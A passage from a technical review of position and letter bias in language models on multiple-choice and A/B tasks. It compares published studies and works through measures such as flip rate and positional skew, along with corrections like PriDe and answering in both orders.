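The model avoided the first option equally under all three sets of labels, but it favoured the last option more under some labels than others. Ovcharov describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second". In a separate test that moved the right answer through the four places, Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12.2% when it came first to 65.0% when it came last. By contrast, OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 spread its choices almost evenly.

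The lean would matter less in a normal exam than these figures suggest, because hiding the question removes most of the evidence. The labels were also always in their usual order. The Latin A, the Cyrillic A and the digit 1 all mark the first item in a list, so a model that avoids labels meaning "first" would give the same results as one that avoids the first place. Shuffling the labels would separate these two possibilities.

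In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where each model put the right answer. With labels on the options, the models used some places more than others. Without labels, nine of the ten put the right answer first more often. DeepSeek-Reasoner's share of right answers in first place rose from 28.5% to 55.2%, and across all the models the odds of a right answer in first place rose by 76%. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put about 11% of the right answers first with or without labels, and without them it favoured third place.

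Tang and colleagues conclude that labels reduce a model's preference for the first place. That would be the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found, but the tasks are very different. A model that writes a question has to invent the options, and it may produce the right answer before the wrong ones. Labels may make the output look more like an exam, where right answers are usually spread across the positions. So this result is good evidence that a model can favour a place without any letters, but weak evidence about how a model chooses between two sentences it did not write.

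### What could reconcile the results

The simplest explanation is that models differ in whether they prefer a letter or a place in the list. Within one model family, Wei and colleagues found one model that preferred a place and two that preferred a letter, so there is no reason to expect a study of Llama and Falcon models from 2023 to describe Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The studies also measure different things. The spread of recall captures a preference that points the same way across many questions. The share of changed choices also counts changes that cancel out, such as when moving an option to first place helps it on some questions and hurts it on others. This difference may explain the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zheng and colleagues found almost no spread in its recall without labels, while Wei and colleagues found that 31.0% of its MMLU answers changed when the lines moved and 24.2% when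 the labels did. The two groups used different releases of the model, so the comparison isn't exact.

Removing the labels to test for token bias may also remove a preference for a place in the list. The attention heads that Lieberum and colleagues studied find the chosen option's letter partly by its position, and a preference for a place could enter at that step. That preference would disappear when the model writes out the option instead of its letter, and the removal test would wrongly count it as token bias. The shuffling test doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence for token bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Zheng and colleagues extend only the removal result to most of their other models, and Alzahrani and colleagues got mixed results when they shuffled.

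Both biases therefore exist, and their relative strength varies between models. The claim that token bias is the main cause fits some models from 2023, but later evidence doesn't support it as a general rule. None of these studies used minimal pairs, so it is unknown whether Mixtral favoured the letter A or the first sentence. Giving Mixtral the BLiMP pairs in all four prompts would show which it favoured.

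Asking each question in the usual two orders cancels a constant preference for either a letter or a place in the list, as long as each sentence appears once under each letter. Zheng and colleagues likewise designed their correction, PriDe, to remove the combined preference without separating the two.

### Where the preferences come from

The preference may come from the training data. If C is the right answer more often than A in exam questions on the web, a model could learn to favour C when it is unsure. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that models tend to give answers that are common in their training text.

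Zheng and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent preference among models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suggest that the preference comes from an interaction between the content and order of the data, the size of the model and the training settings. This is speculation, since they didn't train any models to test it. Their finding doesn't rule out the data as a cause, because models of different sizes can learn different things from the same text.

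Models in the Llama 2 family favour different options. When Alzahrani and colleagues put every right answer under the same letter, the 7B base model scored highest when that letter was A (66.4%, compared with 41.8% in the original order), its chat version when it was B, and the 13B and 70B models when it was C. Further training can evidently change the favoured option, as it did for Mixtral on the English pairs.

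The wording of the prompt and the method of reading the answer probably also affect which letter a model prefers. Alzahrani and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters on MMLU and found that the 7B chat model did far better when the correct answer was B than when it was A. When Wei and colleagues had the same model write its choice in double square brackets on ARC-Challenge, it chose A 57.4% of the time, although A was correct only 22.6% of the time. The difference in subject matter between the benchmarks is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues found that a model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects when the prompt stayed the same. They also found that worked examples could reverse a preference. Llama 30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five.

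Models from the same family resembled each other more when they wrote questions than when they answered them. Tang and colleagues found that Llama models often put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. One possible reason is that models imitate the exams in their training data more directly when writing a question than when answering one.

### Why the lean mainly decides close questions

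In the simple model of A/B answers, the lean toward one option changes the answer only when the question is close. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) proposed much the same explanation in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They suggested that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top choices is right, because its preference for certain places in the list then determines the answer.

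Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five sets of questions. For each question, they used the right answer to look for the orders of the answer options that would help and hurt the model most. On logic puzzles with three options, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84.2% with the worst orders to 97.3% with the best, and InstructGPT's from 24.6% to 98.7%. No fixed order would produce these extremes, but they show how many answers depended on the order.

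Three findings support their explanation, though none is conclusive:

- The gap between the best and worst orders was larger where the models made more errors. Some of this is built in, because a question that a model gets right in every order adds nothing to either figure.
- More than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order also affected InstructGPT. Many had two similar options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" for items in shops.
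- When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models replied "yes" for over 94% of the sensitive questions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka give no figure for the other questions, so the models may have said "yes" to those as well.

They also kept only each model's two favourite options, and accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4 scored 84.2% on CommonsenseQA with two options and 84.3% with all five. This more directly shows that each model was already choosing between two options, though they take it as further evidence of position bias. They never changed the labels separately from the order, so a preference for letters could explain their results equally well. Zheng and colleagues made the same criticism.

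Zheng and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer probabilities by sampling 100 answers per question. PriDe, which divides out a model's average preference for each letter, changed 4.0% of this model's MMLU answers. On those questions, the model's original choice had an average probability of 46%, compared with 86% overall. The new answer was nearly always the option with the second-highest probability. This fits the explanation but isn't independent evidence for it, because any modest constant correction would mostly change answers where the top two options had similar probabilities.

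A better test averages the model's probabilities over several orders, with each option appearing once under each letter. This doesn't require the preference to be constant. It changed 15.1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. Their average original probability was 63%, so the changes were still concentrated on less certain questions, but less strongly. Averaging also changed almost four times as many answers as PriDe did, which suggests that a constant preference for a letter or place explains only part of the model's sensitivity to order. The rest may come from effects that vary from question to question, such as which options the model compares with each other.

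Wei and colleagues also found that, across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the three commercial models and the largest Llama 2 changed their answers more often in subjects where their accuracy was lower. This pattern was weak or absent in the two smaller Llama 2 models, which had low accuracy in most subjects and so had few easy questions on which the evidence could outweigh a preference for a letter or position.

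## Whether stronger models, written answers and reasoning remove the preference

Stronger models, written answers and reasoning before the answer all reduce the effect of order in some tests, but those tests rarely show why. The preference itself may have shrunk. Or, if it decides only close questions, the model may have better evidence, so fewer questions are close. In that case, the preference will affect answers again on harder questions.

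### Model size and the accuracy gap

The broadest recent test is by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They gave eight models the roughly 14,000 four-option questions of MMLU and ran the whole test four times, with every right answer at A, then at B, C and D. Their measure is the gap between the best and the worst of the four accuracies:

$$\Delta = \max_k \text{accuracy}_k - \min_k \text{accuracy}_k$$

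$k$ is the position of the right answer. The letters stayed in their usual order, so the gap combines any preference for a letter with any preference for a position. The table shows the gap in percentage points for models that answered directly and models that first reasoned step by step.

| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
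| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but the trend is weak beyond the smallest model, which clearly has the most. Averaged over the four prompts, the gap is 20.7 points for Qwen3 1.7B and between 3.8 and 8.2 for the other seven models, with the lowest at 32B. When the models answered directly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a larger gap than Qwen3 8B, which is about 200 times smaller.

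Worked examples don't reliably remove the preference either. Five examples widened the gap for three of the eight models when they answered directly, and Qwen3 1.7B lost 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples favoured some letters. Megagon's *Order Matters*, an earlier research post, also reports that adding examples doesn't necessarily shrink the difference between the best and worst orders.

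A model with a small gap in English may have a large one in another language. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English, 20.8 in Chinese and between 4.1 and 6.0 in Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. Qwen3 32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. The other languages had only 1,425 questions each, so chance could produce a gap of up to about two points, but not 20.

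### How high accuracy hides a lean

The accuracy gap depends on how hard the questions are, even if the lean never changes. The table gives accuracy on two-option tests of different difficulty for a hypothetical language model that would answer A 62% of the time if it had no evidence. The figures come from the signal detection model used earlier to estimate Mixtral's accuracy without its lean.

| Accuracy without the lean | Accuracy when A is right | Accuracy when B is right | Gap |
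|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71.0% | 48.1% | 22.9 points |
| 75% | 83.5% | 64.6% | 18.9 points |
| 90% | 94.3% | 83.7% | 10.6 points |
| 98% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 3.0 points |

The preference is the same in every row. On the easiest test, it causes so few wrong answers that it would not show up in a small sample.

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, found this limit in practice by giving four commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, questions from five MMLU subjects with the options in every possible order. The bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The strongest current models score above that range on MMLU, and Tamba argues that a null result for them means the bias can't be measured, not that the models are unbiased.

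The exact range depends partly on sample size, because a larger test can detect a smaller preference. Tamba's 24,000 calls work out at 50 questions per subject for each model, if every question appeared in all 24 orders. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five randomly ordered options in 22.1% of 29,580 answers about escalation, compared with 20% for an even spread. That difference is far too large to be chance, but a test with a few hundred answers would probably have missed it. The lower limit of 60% isn't general either, since Wei and colleagues found nearly absolute preferences in Llama 2 models whose accuracy on WinoGrande was at chance.

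*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no position bias on the entrance exam for US law schools. Shuffling the options changed the result on 0.5–6.2% of questions for the strongest models and 25–30% for small ones. The study attributes the small models' changes to randomness because these models gained about as many right answers as they lost. But a steady preference for one letter could produce the same balance, because shuffling moves right answers onto the favoured letter about as often as it moves them off. The study also tested whether models chose some letters more than others, which is better evidence, and found no significant preference.

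Buchanan and Foster (2026) give a clearer demonstration in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They presented every pair in both orders. For seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they counted how often a model chose the same position both times, which meant that the order had decided its choice.

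| Type of pair | Choices that order decided | Average strength of preference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return, the other lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Both have about equal value to the model | 42% | 1.8 |

On the easy pairs, none of the 1,260 choices depended on order. All seven models would have scored perfectly for consistency on a benchmark made only of such pairs. Yet when the same portfolio appeared under both letters, Gemma 4 31B put practically all its probability on one letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same in the part of the study that covered commercial models. Ovcharov had revealed Sonnet's letter preference in a similar way, by hiding the exam questions.

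The portfolio results also show that the size of a lean depends on the options. With identical portfolios, Qwen3 14B favoured one letter by at least 7.7 in log-odds on average, calculated from the published index of how evenly it treated them. Over ordinary pairs, its average lean towards the first option was 1.4. Perhaps the model relies more on the order when nothing else distinguishes the options. A test with identical options can therefore reveal a lean but greatly overstate its size in normal use.

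### Strong models on difficult pairs

Two-option tests are more informative about strong models when those models score well below 100%. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used 200 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Models saw the original post and two replies, and had to identify which reply had persuaded the poster. They were right 60% to 76% of the time.

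Twelve of the 15 models chose the first reply 45–58% of the time. The count includes three Qwen models twice, with and without a thinking mode. The other three, Gemma 27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, chose the second reply 60–65.5% of the time. A model with 70% accuracy overall that chose the second reply 65% of the time would be right on 85% of the pairs where the persuasive reply came second, but only 55% of those where it came first.

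Model strength doesn't explain which models leaned. Gemma 27B did, though it was more accurate than the 4B and 12B versions, which were close to balanced. The balanced results are weak evidence about A/B prompting, because the models didn't choose a letter. To reduce position bias, Zamani and colleagues had them rate both replies from 1 to 4, with no ties, and counted the higher-rated reply as the choice. With only 200 pairs, a model with no lean could also easily pick the first reply between 43% and 57% of the time by chance.

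A roughly even split between A and B can also hide choices that depend on the order, with the model favoring A on some pairs and B on others. Only a test that shows each pair in both orders can detect this. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests recent reasoning models this way. Each of its 1,858 pairs consists of an experiment proposal based on a published machine learning paper and a copy edited to contain one methodological flaw. The edit typically changes 2% of the text. The model sees each pair in both orders and has to pick the sounder proposal each time.

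Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. If $p$ is the first figure and $b$ the second, its choice changed with the order on $2(p - b)$, or about 46%, of pairs. That is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but Opus 4.6 wasn't guessing at random, since it was right in both orders about four times as often as it was wrong in both. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, were right in both orders on 78–79% of pairs and, by the same formula, changed their choice on somewhat under a fifth.

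These rates are specific to hard questions. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some of their models had solved in both orders, which inflates the share of inconsistent answers among the rest. People who checked a sample of the pairs judged about 86% valid, so some of the inconsistency may also come from pairs without a clear answer. Still, better models were more consistent on the same material, though even the best were sometimes inconsistent.

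Order can matter even more when the question is one of taste. In a benchmark by @LechMazur (2026), models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. When the versions swapped places, the median model changed its verdict in 45% of decisive cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. Random choices would change only half the time, so GPT-5.4's verdicts must often have depended on the order.

### Written answers

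Some of the apparent preference comes from how researchers read the answer. Suppose a chat model has a 95% chance of beginning its reply with "Sure", a 3% chance of beginning with A and a 1% chance of beginning with C. A program that compares the letter probabilities records A, but the model writes "Sure! The answer is C." The program compared two unlikely openings, and their probabilities may not match the answer the model gives later in its reply.

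Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, followed up on *My Answer is C*, which had compared letters with written answers on opinion questions. They used MMLU, asked for a single letter, and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply, which it did correctly for more than 99% of test replies. They also reshuffled each question's options several times and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same option and 2 if it chooses each of four options equally often.

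| Model | First letter and written answer differ | Accuracy, first letter | Accuracy, written | Scatter, first letter | Scatter, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For Gemma and Llama 2, written answers were more accurate and depended less on the order of the options. For Mistral, which usually began with the letter as asked, using them made almost no difference. This suggests that reading the text removes a measurement error but not the model's own sensitivity to order. For all four models, shuffling the options still made the written answers vary more than typing errors or swapped words did.

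Part of the mismatch arose simply because Llama 2 began its replies with a space and Gemma often began with "Answer:", so the first token wasn't where the letter would appear. Wang and colleagues tried reading a later token, which reduced the mismatch slightly but didn't eliminate it. For the two models with mismatches above 50%, the written answers were also less biased than first-letter probabilities corrected with Zheng and colleagues' PriDe method.

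The A/B results of Ide and colleagues may have the same problem. Their software allowed only A or B, so some of the recorded letters may not match what the model would have written. Nobody has published the written answers for comparison.

Written letters also show bias. In later work, Li and colleagues scored the letters that models wrote and still found gaps of up to 15.3 points when models answered directly and were given no examples. Researchers haven't settled on one method. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites the finding that written answers are more robust than the first letter's probabilities when the two disagree, but it still uses those probabilities.

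### Reasoning before answering

In the MMLU results of Li and colleagues, adding "Let's think step by step", so that a model writes out its reasoning before giving a letter, shrank the gap for six of the eight models. For Qwen3 235B it fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points. The gap stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With five worked examples of reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 8.1, the largest of any model with that prompt.

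Li and colleagues also tested thinking modes, in which a model produces a long chain of reasoning before it replies, and describe thinking models as "nearly immune" to position bias. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across the four positions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, already nearly even with ordinary step-by-step prompts, became slightly less accurate. MMLU is also a benchmark where high accuracy can hide a position preference.

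Buchanan and Foster got the opposite result with their portfolios. They asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and estimated each model's average lean towards the first option from its log-odds with the options in both orders. The lean grew in three models and changed direction in Qwen3 8B.

Reasoning also made most of the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, so a larger lean in log-odds might not have changed more choices. To account for this, the last two columns of the table show a new calculation, the lean divided by the change in log-odds that one extra percentage point of expected return produces. The result is how much extra return the second portfolio would need to cancel the lean, with the paper's measure of risk held constant. A negative number means a lean towards the second portfolio.

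| Model | Lean, direct | Lean, with reasoning | Return to cancel it, direct | Return to cancel it, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 point | −1.9 points |

The lean grew in all four models, even relative to their stronger preferences. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may create a new dependence on order, or may justify a choice that the order had already influenced. They report only average leans, not how many choices changed with the order when the models reasoned. The reversal in Qwen3 8B also deserves some caution because its direct lean was already unstable, at +0.30 on the portfolio pairs in the table and about −1.0 on randomly selected pairs.

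In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian and colleagues looked more closely at the reasoning on pairs that a model got right in only one order. They had another model check whether the explanation for the right choice identified the flaw, and for Opus 4.6 it did in 92% of cases. They take this as evidence that the right answers weren't lucky guesses. However, the two proposals are nearly identical, so a model that preferred the original only because of its position would have little except the edited passage to cite as a reason. In one example, a model criticised a flawed design for excluding certain failures when the original came first, and praised the same exclusion when the original came second.

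Order affected models even on pairs they got right in both orders. Several models, most clearly the Claude Opus models, reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second. These differences were much smaller for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Gemini's confidence ratings can't be used to detect an effect because it reported high confidence on every pair.

### Why reasoning helps in one test and not in another

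Model size can't explain the conflict. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B, and reasoning reduced its accuracy gap on MMLU from 6.6 to 5.0 points but reversed and enlarged its lean between portfolios. Qwen3 1.7B, which is smaller than any of the portfolio models, had one of the largest improvements on MMLU.

Having a right answer seems a more promising explanation, since MMLU questions have one and most choices between risk and return don't. But the pairs in *Tampered ML* also have a right answer, and reasoning models still changed many of their choices when the order changed. Reasoning may have reduced the problem without removing it, but the study didn't run the same models without reasoning to check.

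All three studies better fit the idea that the effect of reasoning depends on whether it can find evidence that separates the options. Working through a chemistry question can rule out three of the four answers. But two portfolios of equal value remain equal however long a model thinks about them, and the model may miss a subtle flaw in an experiment. In such cases it still has to choose, and perhaps it often starts its argument with the option it read first.

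The two measures also differ. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, which improves whenever the evidence gets stronger, while Buchanan and Foster estimated the lean itself. If a model would score 75% without a lean and reasoning raised that to 90%, the unchanged lean in the earlier example would produce a gap of 10.6 points instead of 18.9. Reasoning could therefore shrink the gap on MMLU without shrinking the lean, and the published gaps can't rule this out. *GYROval* (2026), in a summary of earlier research, says that step-by-step prompting doesn't eliminate option bias.

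The type of task could also be the cause, because no study has varied it separately from difficulty. For a cleaner test, a researcher could sort BLiMP's minimal pairs by how strongly in-template LP favours the good sentence, then ask the same models about each pair in both orders, with and without reasoning. If reasoning reduced order-dependent choices on the clear pairs but not on the close ones, the strength of the evidence would explain the conflict. If it reduced them equally on both, that would suggest the conflict comes from the difference between judging grammar and choosing portfolios.

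## Measuring the preference and cancelling it

The share of "A" answers gives only a minimum for how many choices depended on the order, as it did for Mixtral. To get the actual number, a researcher has to ask about every pair in both orders.

Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs in both orders, which makes 200 answers per model. If a model picks the same sentence of a pair both times, it answers "A" once and "B" once, because the sentence changes letter when the order is swapped. If it picks a different sentence the second time, it gives the same letter twice.

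| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence in both orders | 70 pairs | 82 pairs |
| "A" in both orders | 24 pairs | 18 pairs |
| "B" in both orders | 6 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Total "A" answers | 70 + 48 = 118 | 82 + 36 = 118 |
| Share of "A" | 59% | 59% |

Swapping the order changed the first model's choice on 30 pairs and the second's on 18, yet both answered "A" 59% of the time. A third model could change its choice on all 100 pairs, answering "A" both times on 59 and "B" both times on 41, and still answer "A" 59% of the time. Comparing accuracy for the two letters doesn't separate these models either, since all three are 18 points more accurate when the right answer is A than when it is B.

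### Flip rate and positional skew

Ok and colleagues separate two quantities that are combined in the share of "A" answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option when the order changes. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters, measured as a standard deviation. They proved that the product of the two equals the spread of letter shares over the whole test, as long as every option appears equally often in every position.

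The proof is short for two options. Let $F$ be the flip rate and $a$ the share of flipping pairs on which the model answered "A" both times. Pairs that don't flip give half their answers to A, so

$$\text{share of A} = \frac{1-F}{2} + F a$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\text{share of A} - \frac{1}{2} = F\left(a - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With two letters, the standard deviation of their shares is the distance of either share from one half. Ignoring signs, the left side is therefore the spread for the whole test, and the bracket on the right is the positional skew. The first model has a flip rate of 0.30 and a skew of 0.30. The second has a flip rate of 0.18 and the largest possible skew, 0.50. Multiplying flip rate by skew gives 0.09 for both models.

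The identity is arithmetic and can't explain why a model flips, but it shows how a single bias score can mislead. Ok and colleagues found nearly the same spread for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, where it seldom flipped but leaned strongly, and for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on a logic test, where it flipped often but leaned weakly. When they compared base models with their tuned versions, the spread and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in about one in six of the cases where both changes were clear. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) also reports flips separately from the spread of recall.

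A low flip rate is less impressive on an easy test. With two options, every flipping pair produces exactly one wrong answer, so the flip rate can't exceed twice the error rate. A model that is 90% accurate can flip on at most 20% of pairs. On the two-option benchmarks that Ok and colleagues used, more accurate models flipped less, but the correlation (−0.74) was no stronger than this limit alone would produce. On four-option tests where the limit had no effect, the correlation was still −0.88, so accuracy and stability are also related for other reasons.

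Some flips have nothing to do with order. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models the same questions twice in the same order and compared how many answers changed with how many changed after a reordering. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers on a repeat and 1.6% after a reordering, and GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers after a reordering (21.0%) than on a repeat (16.8%). Anyone who measures flips in a commercial model therefore needs repeats for comparison. If few pairs flip, the skew also needs to be compared with chance. With 30 flipping pairs and no lean, chance would produce an average skew of about 0.07.

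Counting flips also misses any lean too weak to change the answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much an option's probability varies between orders. If the good sentence has a probability of 95% under A and 60% under B, the answer doesn't flip, but the probability differs by 35 points. On very easy pairs, a lean barely affects even this measure. With evidence of 6 and a lean of 0.8, the two probabilities are 99.9% and 99.5%. In log-odds, the lean shifts the result by the same 0.8 however easy the pair is.

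### Adding the evidence from both orders

The simplest repair, telling the model to ignore the order, did not help when Zheng and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They told the model that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, and the spread of its recall on MMLU rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1.

Counterbalancing works better because it cancels the lean after the model has answered. Write $e$ for the evidence in favour of the good sentence and $\ell$ for the lean towards A, both in log-odds. The good sentence benefits from the lean in one order and suffers from it in the other:

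$$\text{log-odds of the good sentence under A} = e + \ell$$

$$\text{log-odds of the good sentence under B} = e - \ell$$

The sum is $2e$, so the lean cancels. In the earlier example, with evidence of 0.5 and a lean of 0.8, the two values are 1.3 and −0.3. They add up to 1.0, so the combined answer is right even though the model chose the wrong sentence in one of the orders. A researcher doesn't need to know which sentence is good to use this method. They can compute the sum for either sentence and choose that sentence if the sum is positive. The lean can differ between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair.

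Averaging the two probabilities leads to the same choice as summing the log-odds, provided the probabilities of "A" and "B" add up to 1. If the good sentence has probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ in the two orders, their average is above one half exactly when $P_1$ is greater than $1 - P_2$, which is also exactly when the sum of the log-odds is positive. With more than two options, the two rules can disagree.

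This method is easy to confuse with other ways of handling order. Suppose every pair in a test has evidence of 0.5 and a lean of 0.8, so the model always answers "A".

| Procedure | Prompts per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Show each pair once, in a random order | 1 | About 50% |
| Show each pair in both orders and average the two accuracies | 2 | 50% |
| Show each pair in both orders and add the log-odds | 2 | 100% |

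Random placement, which Ide and colleagues used, balances the errors but doesn't remove them. Averaging the accuracies from both orders, as Hu and Levy did, has the same expected result with less random variation, and it also shows in which pairs the model's chosen sentence changes with the order. Only the last procedure, which Pasternak used, lets the evidence from one order outweigh the letter preference in the other.

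This method needs probabilities. If a commercial model returns only a letter, each sentence in a flipping pair gets one vote, so the pair is tied. Sampling many answers in each order can replace the missing probabilities, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reporting ties as ties, or counting a pair as correct only if the model is right in both orders, needs fewer queries. If the first model in the opening example is right on 60 of the 70 pairs that don't flip, it scores 75% by average accuracy and 60% by the stricter rule.

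The two orders also can't test the equation behind them, because two log-odds are always enough to solve for $e$ and $\ell$, even if the model compares the sentences less well in one order than in the other. The four prompts that separate letter from place can test it, because they give four measurements of three unknowns. If the effects aren't additive, the four values won't fit the equation.

With more than two options, researchers usually rotate the list so that each option appears under every letter once. Ok and colleagues used a question about what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered "A" in all four rotations, so it was right only when heat was under A. But in the other three rotations heat still had a probability of 44%, 44% and 32%, and the rest went to the option under A, which was different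 each time. Averaged over the four rotations, heat has by far the highest probability.

Rotation doesn't remove every effect of order, because it mostly preserves which option follows which. In *Bits or permutations?*, which tested two small Qwen3 models, averaging over all four rotations of a list gave a different answer from averaging over all four rotations of the reversed list 15–19% of the time. A/B prompting avoids this problem because two options have only two orders.

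### Estimating the lean once and subtracting it

Both orders also reveal the lean itself. The log-odds of "A" are $e + \ell$ when the good sentence is under A and $-e + \ell$ when it is under B. Their mean is

$$\frac{(e + \ell) + (-e + \ell)}{2} = \ell$$

This is the idea behind PriDe, the correction by Zheng and colleagues. A researcher asks a small sample of the questions, typically 5%, with the options in several orders, computes the model's prior for each letter on each question, and averages these into one global prior. The researcher then asks each remaining question once and divides the probability of each letter by its prior. With two options, this means subtracting the lean from the log-odds of "A". The method doesn't require knowing the right answers.

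In the example, a lean of 0.8 corresponds to a prior of 69% for A. When the good sentence is under B, the log-odds of "A" are 0.3. Subtracting 0.8 gives −0.5, so the corrected answer is "B", which is right. With a 5% sample, the method needs 1.05 prompts per pair, while counterbalancing needs 2. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated priors were stable for samples between 2% and 20%.

PriDe's drawback is its stronger assumption. Both methods assume that the lean stays the same when a pair changes order, but PriDe also assumes that it is the same for all pairs. The next table shows what happens when the lean differs between pairs. The estimated lean is 0.8 throughout, and each value is the log-odds of the good sentence, so a positive number means a correct answer.

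| Evidence | Actual lean | Uncorrected, good under A / under B | After PriDe, good under A / under B | Both orders added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 / 1.2 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 / −0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 / −1.5 | 1.7 / −0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.3 / 1.3 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 / −1.3 | −0.5 / −0.5 | −1.0 |

PriDe corrects the second pair but not the third, where the actual lean is larger than the estimate. It makes the fourth pair worse, because the model had no lean there and subtracting 0.8 creates one towards B. If a model leaned strongly towards A on half the pairs and equally strongly towards B on the rest, the estimate would be zero and PriDe would change nothing, even though the order of the options decided many of the answers.

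Buchanan and Foster found such variation with identical portfolios. When Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior on one group of subjects and applied it to another, the correction still reduced the bias. However, accuracy sometimes fell slightly if the subjects were very different, such as humanities and school science. They recommend estimating the prior again whenever the material changes. For minimal pairs, this could mean a separate estimate for each kind of grammatical contrast.

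### The two corrections on 41 models

Ok and colleagues compared the methods on the same questions. They tested 41 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including base, tuned and reasoning-trained versions, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question. To combine orders, they multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order, which is the same as adding the logarithms. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options. The first two columns show average changes in the logarithm of each quantity, converted into percentages.

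| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy gap between letters | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions always answered with the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reversal combined | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then the combination | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

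PriDe mainly changed which letters the flipping answers fell on, while combining orders mainly reduced the number of flips. The two methods seem about equally good if you measure only the accuracy gap, but PriDe seems useless if you measure only flips.

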